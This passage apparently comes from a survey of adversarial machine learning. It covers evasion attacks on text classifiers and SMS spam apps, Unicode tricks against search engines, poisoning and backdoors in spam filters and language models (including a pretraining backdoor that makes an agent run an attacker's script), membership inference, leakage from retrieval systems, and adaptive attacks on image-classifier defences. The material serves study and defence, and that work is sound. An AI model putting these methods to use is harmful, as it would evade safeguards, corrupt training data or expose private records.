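Other attacks rewrite several words at once. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, repeatedly hid three consecutive words, had BERT fill the gap with a similar number, and scored the result. The score penalises text that is less fluent than the original, drifts too far from its meaning, or is still classified correctly. The attack always accepts a rewrite that improves the score. It accepts a worse one with probability exp(new score − old score), so it can make changes that help only in combination with later ones. Every ten steps, it undoes any edits that aren't needed for the misclassification. On short film reviews, this took 15.8 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for TextFooler. A current chatbot can write a whole new sales pitch in one request, which leaves no original wording for a filter to recognise.

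All these methods start again for each message. A universal trigger is a short phrase that an attacker can add to any input. To find one, the attacker looks for the phrase *t* that maximises the average loss over many texts:

maximise (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*t* + *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Here *t* + *x*ᵢ means text *i* with the phrase attached. The attacker can average HotFlip's estimate over the same texts to decide which word of the phrase to change next. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), Wallace and colleagues optimised such triggers in 2019 with white-box access and found that they could also transfer to other models. These triggers resemble the reusable "good words" that Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer collected in 2005, except that the phrase can be meaningless. A trigger suits a large campaign because the attacker only has to search for it once, but a provider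 that sees the same odd phrase in a million messages can block it.

### Changing the characters behind the text

Computers store text as numbered characters, and the Unicode standard has more than 140,000 of them. Different sequences of characters can look identical on screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used this to alter what a model receives while leaving what a person sees almost unchanged. They tested four kinds of edit:

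- Invisible characters, such as a space of zero width inside a word.
- Homoglyphs, which look alike but have different numbers, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "a".
- Reorderings, which store the letters in one order and use control characters to display them in another.
- Deletions, which add a character followed by a control character that erases it from the display.

These edits work mainly by disrupting tokenisation, the step that splits text into units in a model's vocabulary. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a paper on attacking fact-checking systems, explains that the altered word becomes either an "unknown" marker or a string of wrong fragments. The classifier then loses the evidence the word provided. In one example from *Bad Characters*, inserting hidden deletions into an insult lowered its score from a toxicity classifier from 96.8% to 8.2%.

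Boucher and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to choose where to place the characters, keeping the most damaging variants and recombining them. Three insertions broke most of the models they tested. Systems from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face were all vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of edit.

Criminals had already found some of these tricks. Boucher and colleagues cite a 2018 discussion among developers of the SpamAssassin mail filter about zero-width characters in extortion scams. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing method that put such characters inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's checks in Office 365.

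Search engines have the same weakness because they match a query to pages by the stored characters. Before Boucher and colleagues told Google about the problem, searching for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same phrase with 250 invisible characters added returned none.

A second paper, *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023), turned this into an attack on searchers. The attacker publishes pages that praise a dubious drug, writing its name with altered characters, and then advertises the drug on social media under the same altered name. Anyone who copies the name into a search box finds the attacker's pages, since no other pages contain that exact string, but typing the name brings up ordinary results.

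To test this, the researchers put up a copy of Simple English Wikipedia with eight versions of each article, one normal and seven altered. They used 100 articles for Google and Bing. They measured whether an altered page was missing from the first page of results for a normal query (hiding) and whether it appeared there for a query with the same alteration (surfacing). They report successful attacks on Google, Bing and the open-source engine Elasticsearch, and on the chatbots that Google and Bing then offered. The Google sample was incomplete because they couldn't get every page indexed, even after a year of trying.

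Google resisted some of the alterations. Pages with the zero-width joiner, the character used in the "meaning of life" search, usually appeared for normal queries. Google may have changed its indexing after the first paper, though the experiment can't confirm that.

The attack is of little use to someone who sells hiking boots, because look-alike letters could hide the shop's page from people who type "hiking boots". It suits an attacker who can supply the query as well as the page, or one who wants a document to be hard to find. Boucher and colleagues mention court disclosures and patents as examples of such documents.

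### Tests on deployed filters

Crude edits can work against commercial classifiers. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, a 2017 test by Hosseini and colleagues found that adding spaces or dots between letters drastically changed the scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service.

In a more recent test, reported in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent spam text messages to three phone apps that filter spam and recorded by hand which messages each app flagged. For the visible edits, they changed only common spam words, at most one character per word, and left links, email addresses and phone numbers intact. The table gives the share of spam each app caught.

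| Edit | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Word replaced with a similar one | 72.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 64.7% | 63.2% | 69.7% |
| Space inserted in a word | 47.3% | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| Invisible characters | 42.6% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
| Look-alike characters | 41.2% | 42.7% | 40.4% |

Replacing words did much less damage than inserting spaces, though it has attracted the most elaborate research. Salman and colleagues also checked which hidden edits survive delivery. They sent ten messages of each type to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact, but reordered text did not, because the sending app corrupted the control character. Reordering had fooled classifiers in offline tests, so those tests alone would have overstated the danger.

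These figures measure only how the apps judged the message itself. The researchers used a new SIM card so that the sender's reputation couldn't influence the result. A real spammer also has to get past the phone network's controls. Salman and colleagues also tested models that anyone can download, and some of those results are harder to interpret. One model caught 99.7% of the unaltered messages in the attack test and 17.6% of those with invisible characters, but it had caught only 68.2% of the spam in a larger test.

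Better training helped against visible edits. Salman and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on recent spam, and it caught 99.0% of unaltered messages and 94.1% of those with an inserted space, but only 41.3% of those with look-alike characters.

BERT and its relatives are far smaller than the models behind current chatbots, so these results may not carry over to a filter built from one of those larger models. There is some evidence that the way a language model does the classifying affects how well it resists attacks. The usual method adds a new output layer to the model and trains the whole thing to produce labels. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, instead trained the model to complete a sentence such as "This movie is ___", which is closer to how it learned language. On yes-or-no questions, TextFooler reduced the accuracy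 of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to 28.2% with the usual method and 42.9% with sentence completion. The second model was still vulnerable, since its accuracy before the attack was 82.0%.

### The dispute over preserved meaning

Hauser and colleagues argued that most word-swap attacks on BERT shouldn't count as successes. They estimated that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks from four methods, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, failed to preserve the meaning of the text.

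Crowd workers first judged individual word swaps, 100 from each method. Each swap appeared in a short fragment of text with the changed word highlighted, and five workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was above 5, or "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, 7% of BERT-Attack's, and 3% of those from a similar method called BAE.

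An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every swap was. If a share *q* of swaps is valid and each is independent of the others, then:

share of valid attacks = Σ *p*(*i*) · *q*ⁱ

where *p*(*i*) is the share of attacks that make *i* swaps. With TextFooler's *q* of 0.24, an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps has 5.8% and one with three has 1.4%. Averaged over the attacks that TextFooler actually made, this comes to about 4%.

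The formula assumes independence, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. They expect the error to make their estimate too generous, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes even if each change is acceptable alone. But the estimate could also be too strict, because some texts may have many words with good synonyms, so that valid swaps cluster in the same attacks. In the extreme case where each attack's swaps were either all valid or all invalid, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would pass.

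Jin and colleagues, who developed TextFooler, had reported almost the opposite. Their judges rated the altered film reviews 0.91 on average for similarity to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave them the same label as the originals 92% of the time. Part of the gap arises because Jin and colleagues asked about whole sentences, where one odd word is easy to forgive, while Hauser and colleagues pointed to the word that had changed. Such details can change the answers. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that swapping "good" and "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence.

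A text can also lose some of its meaning without changing category. Raman and colleagues found that people were 23% more likely to think an adversarial example had been tampered with than a normal text, and that their accuracy in labelling adversarial examples was 11% lower. Accuracy would have fallen much further if nearly all the examples had changed category. There is good evidence that most attacks distort the text, but not that most change the correct label.

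Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in how TextFooler checks whether a sentence has kept its meaning. After each swap, TextFooler compares the new sentence with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes in meaning can add up. When they made it compare with the original, its success rate against an ordinary BERT model fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

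A better search can recover part of that loss. When Xu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.95 to the original, TextFooler succeeded on only 16.8% of AG News stories, while their own rewriting attack succeeded on 54.1%. But a sentence encoder calculated that similarity, and a high score doesn't guarantee that people will agree. BAE requires a score of 0.936, yet its swaps got the lowest human ratings of the four methods.

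Hauser and colleagues also supported their case with a simple defence. During training, they swapped many of the important words in each text for loosely similar ones to make the model less sensitive to such changes. When classifying a text, they made eight copies, swapped 40% of the eligible words in each at random, and added up the model's outputs. On AG News, the training step cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 52%, and the random copies reduced it further to 3.9%. Accuracy on normal text fell by less than one percentage point.

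The figures for the other attacks were also below 5%, but the researchers had first weakened those attacks by requiring closer synonyms. That requirement alone had cut BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News from 79% to 21%. The random copies were also tested only in a static evaluation, in which the researchers attacked the model without the copies and then checked how many of the resulting examples still worked when the copies were added. Hauser and colleagues say that a real attacker would face the whole system as a black box, and they leave that test to future work.

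Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the model's confidence scores and send hundreds of queries, and who must produce fluent text with the same meaning as the original. Hauser and colleagues accept these assumptions but show that the attacks do not meet the requirement on the text. This is a fair objection to using the attacks' success rates to measure how well BERT handles language. If an attack changes "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", a model that changes its answer about what the sentence implies may be reading it correctly.

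A spammer doesn't have to meet those conditions, because the message only has to keep selling the product, even with clumsy synonyms or misspelt words. Salman and colleagues model this attacker more closely by keeping the link and phone number unchanged and checking that the message arrives. By that standard, many of the examples that Hauser and colleagues rejected would be good attacks.

The spammer's requirement isn't always looser, though. A message full of strange words may reach the inbox and persuade nobody, and some attackers depend on exact wording. A harasser needs the message to stay insulting, and someone who posts fake reviews needs them to sound like a satisfied customer wrote them. None of these experiments measured whether recipients of the altered messages still clicked the link or bought the product, so they can't show how awkward the wording of spam can be before it stops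 working.

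## Poisoning training data and recovering it

Mail filters are exposed to poisoning attacks because they retrain on recent mail, and anyone can send mail.

Suppose an invented filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in honest mail. It has 1,000 training messages of each kind, and "tender" appears in 2 of the spam messages and 40 of the honest ones. The filter scores the word by comparing the two rates:

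score = spam rate / (spam rate + honest rate) = 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.040) = 4.8%

The word "tender" is therefore good evidence that a message is honest. A building firm that wants a client to miss its rivals' bids sends the client 100 spam messages containing the word. The client marks them as spam, and the filter retrains. The word now appears in 102 of 1,100 spam messages, a rate of 0.093, and its score rises to 0.093 / (0.093 + 0.040), or 70%. If the filter blocks anything above 50%, an honest message whose score depends mainly on this word goes to the junk folder. All 100 labels were correct, so checking them would not reveal the attack.

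### Poisoning a real spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes starts from the same formula, adjusts the scores of rare words toward a preset value, and combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. It labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. The researchers assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the attack emails would enter the training data labelled as spam.

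Adding a word to an attack email raises that word's score and doesn't change the scores of other words. A higher word score never lowers the score of a message that contains the word. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best by including as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues tried a dictionary of 98,568 English words, and then the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list included slang and misspellings that the dictionary lacked.

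The filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When about 100 of the training messages, or 1%, were Usenet attack emails, the filter misclassified 36% of honest mail. The percentage of messages understates the size of the attack because each attack email was very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail, so limiting the length of training messages would weaken this version of the attack.

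The building firm's attack needs less text because it only has to block one kind of message. Nelson and colleagues simulated it with 300 attack emails, a training set of 5,000 messages and 20 legitimate emails as targets. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target, the attack changed the filter's classification of 12 of the 20 targets.

They also tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects messages that do too much harm. On a test set of 50 messages, each dictionary email reduced the number of honest messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two figures rejected every dictionary email and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The defence failed against the attack on a single target, because that attack affects an email that has not arrived yet and so is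 not in the test set.

### Backdoors

The dictionary attack does general damage, while the building firm's attack aims to cause one particular error. Vassilev and colleagues list availability poisoning and targeted poisoning, which roughly match these two aims. They also list backdoor poisoning, which makes a model behave normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

To plant a backdoor in the invented filter, a spammer could pick a phrase that nobody else uses, put it in 100 spam messages, and report them all as "not spam" from accounts the spammer controls. If the filter trains on 10,000 messages including these, treating the phrase as a sign of legitimate mail removes 100 apparent errors and creates none among the other 9,900. Later spam containing the phrase then gets through. The universal triggers described earlier have a similar effect, but an attacker has to find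 them by searching an existing model. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the phrase first, and training on the poisoned messages makes the model respond to it.

An ordinary accuracy test will usually miss this. If a share *r* of the test messages contains the trigger, then:

measured accuracy = (1 − *r*) × accuracy without trigger + *r* × accuracy with trigger

The provider doesn't know the trigger phrase, so the test messages normally don't contain it. In that case *r* is zero and the second term disappears, even if the filter misclassifies every message that contains the trigger. If 5 of 10,000 test messages happened to contain the trigger, accuracy would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points.

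A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so poisoning it doesn't require labels. The attacker supplies documents in which the trigger comes just before the desired output, and the model learns to produce that output after the trigger.

### Getting data into web-scale training sets

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can add to the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways to do it.

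Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Some of the domains on these lists have expired, and whoever buys one can put new images at the old addresses. Researchers who studied several of these datasets found that, at 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of them for $60 a year or less. They bought some of the expired domains, returned "not found" errors to every request, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

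They measured the possible damage on their own copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) without changing any captions, then trained a model on the result. They tried to make the model mislabel one chosen image, and succeeded 60% of the time.

The second attack uses Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but model developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot software goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time an edit for just before the software reaches a given page. Undoing the edit later corrects the live article but not the snapshot. According to a later paper by Souly and colleagues, Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

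Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for signs of the expired-domain attack and found none. They recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, which shows whether the file has changed, and six of the datasets adopted this. The check also rejects images that a site has only resized. For Wikipedia, they suggested taking snapshots in random order or waiting long enough to include moderators' corrections.

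### How many documents a backdoor takes

Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the percentage of data that the attacker controlled, often 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, which suggested that larger models were harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than the percentage.

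The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and a run of random tokens. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and considered an increase of 50 enough to be noticeable.

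The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern also held for a backdoor that switches the model from English to German and for one added during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

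These experiments have limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The researchers put the poison directly into the data and did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later stages of training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

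The attack succeeded 92.7% of the time on the largest model when the trigger was a type of file path that could appear in a normal request, and 10.5% of the time when it was a rare string hidden in the text the agent read. With the file path, it succeeded only 13.1% of the time on the smallest model. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%, so those benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

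In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents are not always enough to plant a backdoor, and the number needed probably depends on the behaviour and on the training that follows. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of data for every model size, so they did not test whether that number stays constant as datasets grow.

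Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor data:

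0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to post on nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, and their estimate may be too high because it doesn't account for spam controls that don't appear in a page's code.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a poison rate of 0.1% raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean instruction tuning, it fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. The effect faded more in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with size. One possible reason is that ordinary tuning data affects a model's general opinions but never contains the trigger needed to train the backdoor away. The two groups also measured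 success differently. A boot seller who wants a chatbot to prefer one brand is closer to Graf and colleagues' attacker, whose poisoning had little effect after tuning.

### Clicks, spam reports and ratings

Outsiders also supply training data when a service learns from its users' behaviour. Suppose a ranker orders pages by the share of searchers who click on them. A rival's page gets 100 clicks from 1,000 views, or 10%, and the boot seller's gets 60, or 6%. If the seller pays for 50 more searches that each end in a click on the shop, its page will have 110 clicks from 1,050 views, or 10.5%, and will move ahead of the rival's.

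There is good evidence that people try to poison training data. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's work against abuse, reports at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to accept it. The paper also describes 4chan users leaving thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push CNN's app down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. It does not report how far the filter's accuracy or the app's rank moved, so these cases don't show whether the attacks did any damage.

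Research on rankers that keep learning from clicks suggests that the damage could be large. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (2023) defines an attack as successful if, over a long period, the ranker recommends the attacker's item almost every time while the number of altered clicks shrinks toward zero relative to the number of rounds. Both conditions can hold because such a ranker gradually stops showing items that seem unpopular. The attacker removes clicks from competing items early on, and once the ranker rarely shows them, few clicks are left to remove.

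*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) reports that similar attacks were effective in experiments on synthetic and real-world data. But an attacker who can erase other people's clicks is much more powerful than the boot seller, who can only add fake ones. The experiments also don't show how many bought clicks would move a page on a live search engine, which may discard suspicious clicks.

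Bursztein recommends limiting how much each user or internet address can contribute to the training data. If each account counts once, the seller's 50 clicks require 50 accounts. That makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because accounts and addresses are sold on black markets that he describes as busy. He also suggests running the new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic, and releasing the new one only if it also passes a fixed set of known cases. Those cases should catch general damage, but they would miss a backdoor unless one of them contained the trigger.

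He also warns against letting complaints lead directly to penalties, or assuming that whoever benefits from fake activity paid for it. Google has seen attackers send fake engagement to innocent people's content to get it penalised. If a search engine demoted every page with suspicious clicks, the boot seller could buy obviously fake clicks for a rival's page.

### Finding out what was in the training set

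Training data can also leak out of a model. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that a patient's record was in the training set reveals that patient's diagnosis.

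The attack works because models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones. High confidence alone proves little, since some records are easy for any model. Bursztein describes attackers building "shadow models" for comparison. They train several on similar data, some with the record and some without it. Suppose the models trained with it give the correct label a probability of 98% on average, and the others 80%. If the target model gives 97%, it was probably trained on the record. If both groups of shadow models had given 97%, the attacker would have learned nothing.

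An attack that identifies most members of a training set can still leave the attacker unsure about any one person it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people were in the training set, and the attack correctly flags 60 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, or 495 people. Only 60 of the 555 flagged people, or 11%, were in the set. For an attacker who wants to expose individuals, a very low false-positive rate matters more than finding most of the members.

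Bursztein names PATE as the best-known defence. It divides the training records among several models, has them vote on each answer, and adds random noise to the result. Each record reaches only one model, so it can change only one vote, and the noise helps to hide that change. The drawback is that each model trains on less data.

### Private documents in a retrieval system

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish information in a model's training data from information the model can access while in use. In a RAG system, a confidential document can leak even though no model trained on it. For example, an employee might ask a company's internal assistant about redundancy terms. The retriever fetches a confidential memo because it matches the question, and the language model quotes the memo in its answer.

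Someone who wants the whole collection can keep asking different questions. If the collection has *N* documents and each question brings back *k* of them at random, the expected share that the attacker has reached after *q* questions is:

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*q*

With 5,000 documents and five retrieved per question, the formula gives an expected recovery of 63% of the documents after 1,000 questions and 95% after 3,000. Real retrieval isn't random, so an attacker who asks about only a few subjects will see the same documents repeatedly, while one who knows what the company works on can reach more of the collection. The formula also assumes that the model reveals everything it receives.

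The company could tell the model to keep certain documents secret, but a cleverly worded question might still draw their text out of the prompt. Checking the employee's permissions before retrieval is safer, because the model can't repeat a memo it never received. Limiting how many questions an employee can ask makes it slower to copy the collection but does little to protect a single memo, which one question may expose. If the company deletes the memo from the collection and its index, the retriever can no longer fetch it, but a model trained on the memo might still reproduce parts of it until the company retrains the model without it.

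## How adaptive attackers broke defences for image classifiers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that researchers have shown don't work. The record is clearest for image classifiers because the attacker may change an image only by a stated amount, so nobody has to argue about whether it still means the same thing, as they do with word swaps in text. Many of these defences left the adversarial examples in place and only stopped the usual attacks from finding them.

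### Defensive distillation

The last layer of a neural classifier turns raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit for class *i*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the classes.

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image. They trained a second network of the same size on those probabilities, again at the high temperature, and then ran it at temperature 1. They expected the second network's output to change less when the input changed slightly. Their attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45%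 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made distilled networks misclassify 96.4% of digits as a class the attacker chose. They modified a standard attack by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other minor changes.

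Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), explains why the earlier attacks had failed. During training at temperature 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. When the temperature is set back to 1, the logits stay that large. If an ordinary network with two classes gives the correct class a logit of 3 and the other a logit of 0, the correct class gets a probability of 95.3%, which leaves a usable gradient. If the logits are 300 and 0, the wrong class gets a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if the image is as close to the decision boundary as before. Dividing the logits by 100 restores the gradient without changing any label.

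Carlini and Wagner wrote a new attack that compares the logits directly, without using the probabilities. It succeeded on every image they tried. They measured distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. For a randomly chosen target class, distillation raised the average distortion from 1.76 to 2.2 for digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 for photographs. The attacker therefore had to change the images somewhat more, but distillation didn't prevent the attack. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing even after the logits were back to normal size.

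### Ten detectors and the joint loss

Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them, rather than classify them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors against three attackers: one who didn't know there was a detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but not the trained parameters. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them.

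Some defences looked effective because they were first tested against weak attacks. A detector that reads a classifier's inner layers caught 99% of adversarial photographs made with simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the best version the two could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal photographs. Another detector relied on a statistical pattern peculiar to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The border pixels of these images are almost always exactly zero, and standard attacks change them slightly. The pattern disappeared on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs.

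To beat a detector that does work against ordinary attacks, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss. Suppose an invented classifier has a margin *m*, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so a negative margin means an error. A detector gives a score *d* and rejects the image if *d* is positive. The attacker can change two input values by at most 0.5 each:

*m* = 2 − 4*δ*₁ − 3*δ*₂

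*d* = −0.8 + 5*δ*₁ − *δ*₂

joint loss = max(*m*, 0) + max(*d*, 0)

The attacker wants the joint loss to reach zero.

| Change (*δ*₁, *δ*₂) | Margin *m* | Detector score *d* | Joint loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.0 | −0.8 | 2.0 | Correct label |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Wrong label, but the detector rejects it |
| (0.2, 0.5) | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | Wrong label, and the detector accepts it |

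An attack on the classifier alone raises both values as far as it can and ends up in the second row. The margin there is already negative, so only the detector's part of the joint loss still has a slope. Following that slope lowers *δ*₁ until the detector accepts the image. This makes the classifier less confident in the wrong answer, but its confidence was higher than the attack needed.

Carlini and Wagner used this two-stage method against a detector that checks whether an image resembles the training examples of its predicted class. It worked on MNIST, but it raised the average distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the changes. The method wasn't needed on CIFAR-10, where the detector already scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

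The form of the joint loss matters a great deal. The most effective of the ten detectors runs an image through the classifier many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner combined its score with the classifier's logits, the detector still caught 60% of their attacks. The score came from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so the search couldn't balance it against the other terms. They replaced it with a loss that is lowest when many random versions of the network give the same wrong label, and then succeeded 98% of the time. The first attack alone would have made the defence look fairly strong. Even after the second, they considered it the only one of the ten that they hadn't completely broken, because on CIFAR-10 it made the attacker use about five times as much distortion,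 although people still couldn't see the changes.

### Three ways to hide a gradient, and the remedies

By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defences against white-box attacks that take many gradient steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design deprives an attacker of useful gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits on the attacker that each defence's paper had set.

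Some defences process the image in a way that has no useful gradient. For example, one reduces the number of colour levels by rounding each pixel value. If it rounds to the nearest 0.1, then 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4. A tiny change to the pixel has no effect, so the gradient is zero.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, including the rounding, and records the loss. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces the rounding step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Since rounding changes each pixel only slightly, the simplest replacement is a function that leaves the pixel unchanged. Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 2 per unit of the rounded pixel. The attacker uses this as the gradient for the original pixel and raises it from 0.42 to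 0.44 and then to 0.46. The last value rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.4, so the loss rises by about 0.2. Because the gradient is approximate, the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement in both directions, the attack worked far less well or not at all.

**Randomness.** Other defences change the image or the network at random, so an attack that works for one random draw may fail on the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation, averages the gradient over many draws:

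gradient ≈ (1/*n*) Σ ∇*L*(*t*ᵢ(*x*), *y*)

where each *t*ᵢ is one random transformation. If four draws give a pixel slopes of 0.9, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, and the attacker should raise the pixel. An attacker who took only the second draw would have lowered it.

One defence resized each image at random and added a random border. The researchers who proposed it called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the choices and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

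A defence may also run an image through a model many times to "clean" it. The gradient through so many stages can shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit. The attacker can avoid computing this gradient by using the smooth replacement described above, or by searching only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged.

The table compares the accuracy under attack that each defence's authors claimed with the accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack.

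| Defence | Authors' figure | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, strongest version | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image toward more probable pixel values) | 46% | 9% |

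Adversarial training alone, which trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, kept 47% accuracy against changes of the same size. Adding thermometer encoding therefore made the model weaker. The combined model had trained against an attack that worked poorly on the encoding, so it hadn't learned to resist a stronger attack.

Athalye and colleagues partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. They found adversarial examples that the generator could produce, so a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged. The real version was imperfect and altered the examples enough to make the attack fail. A second attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

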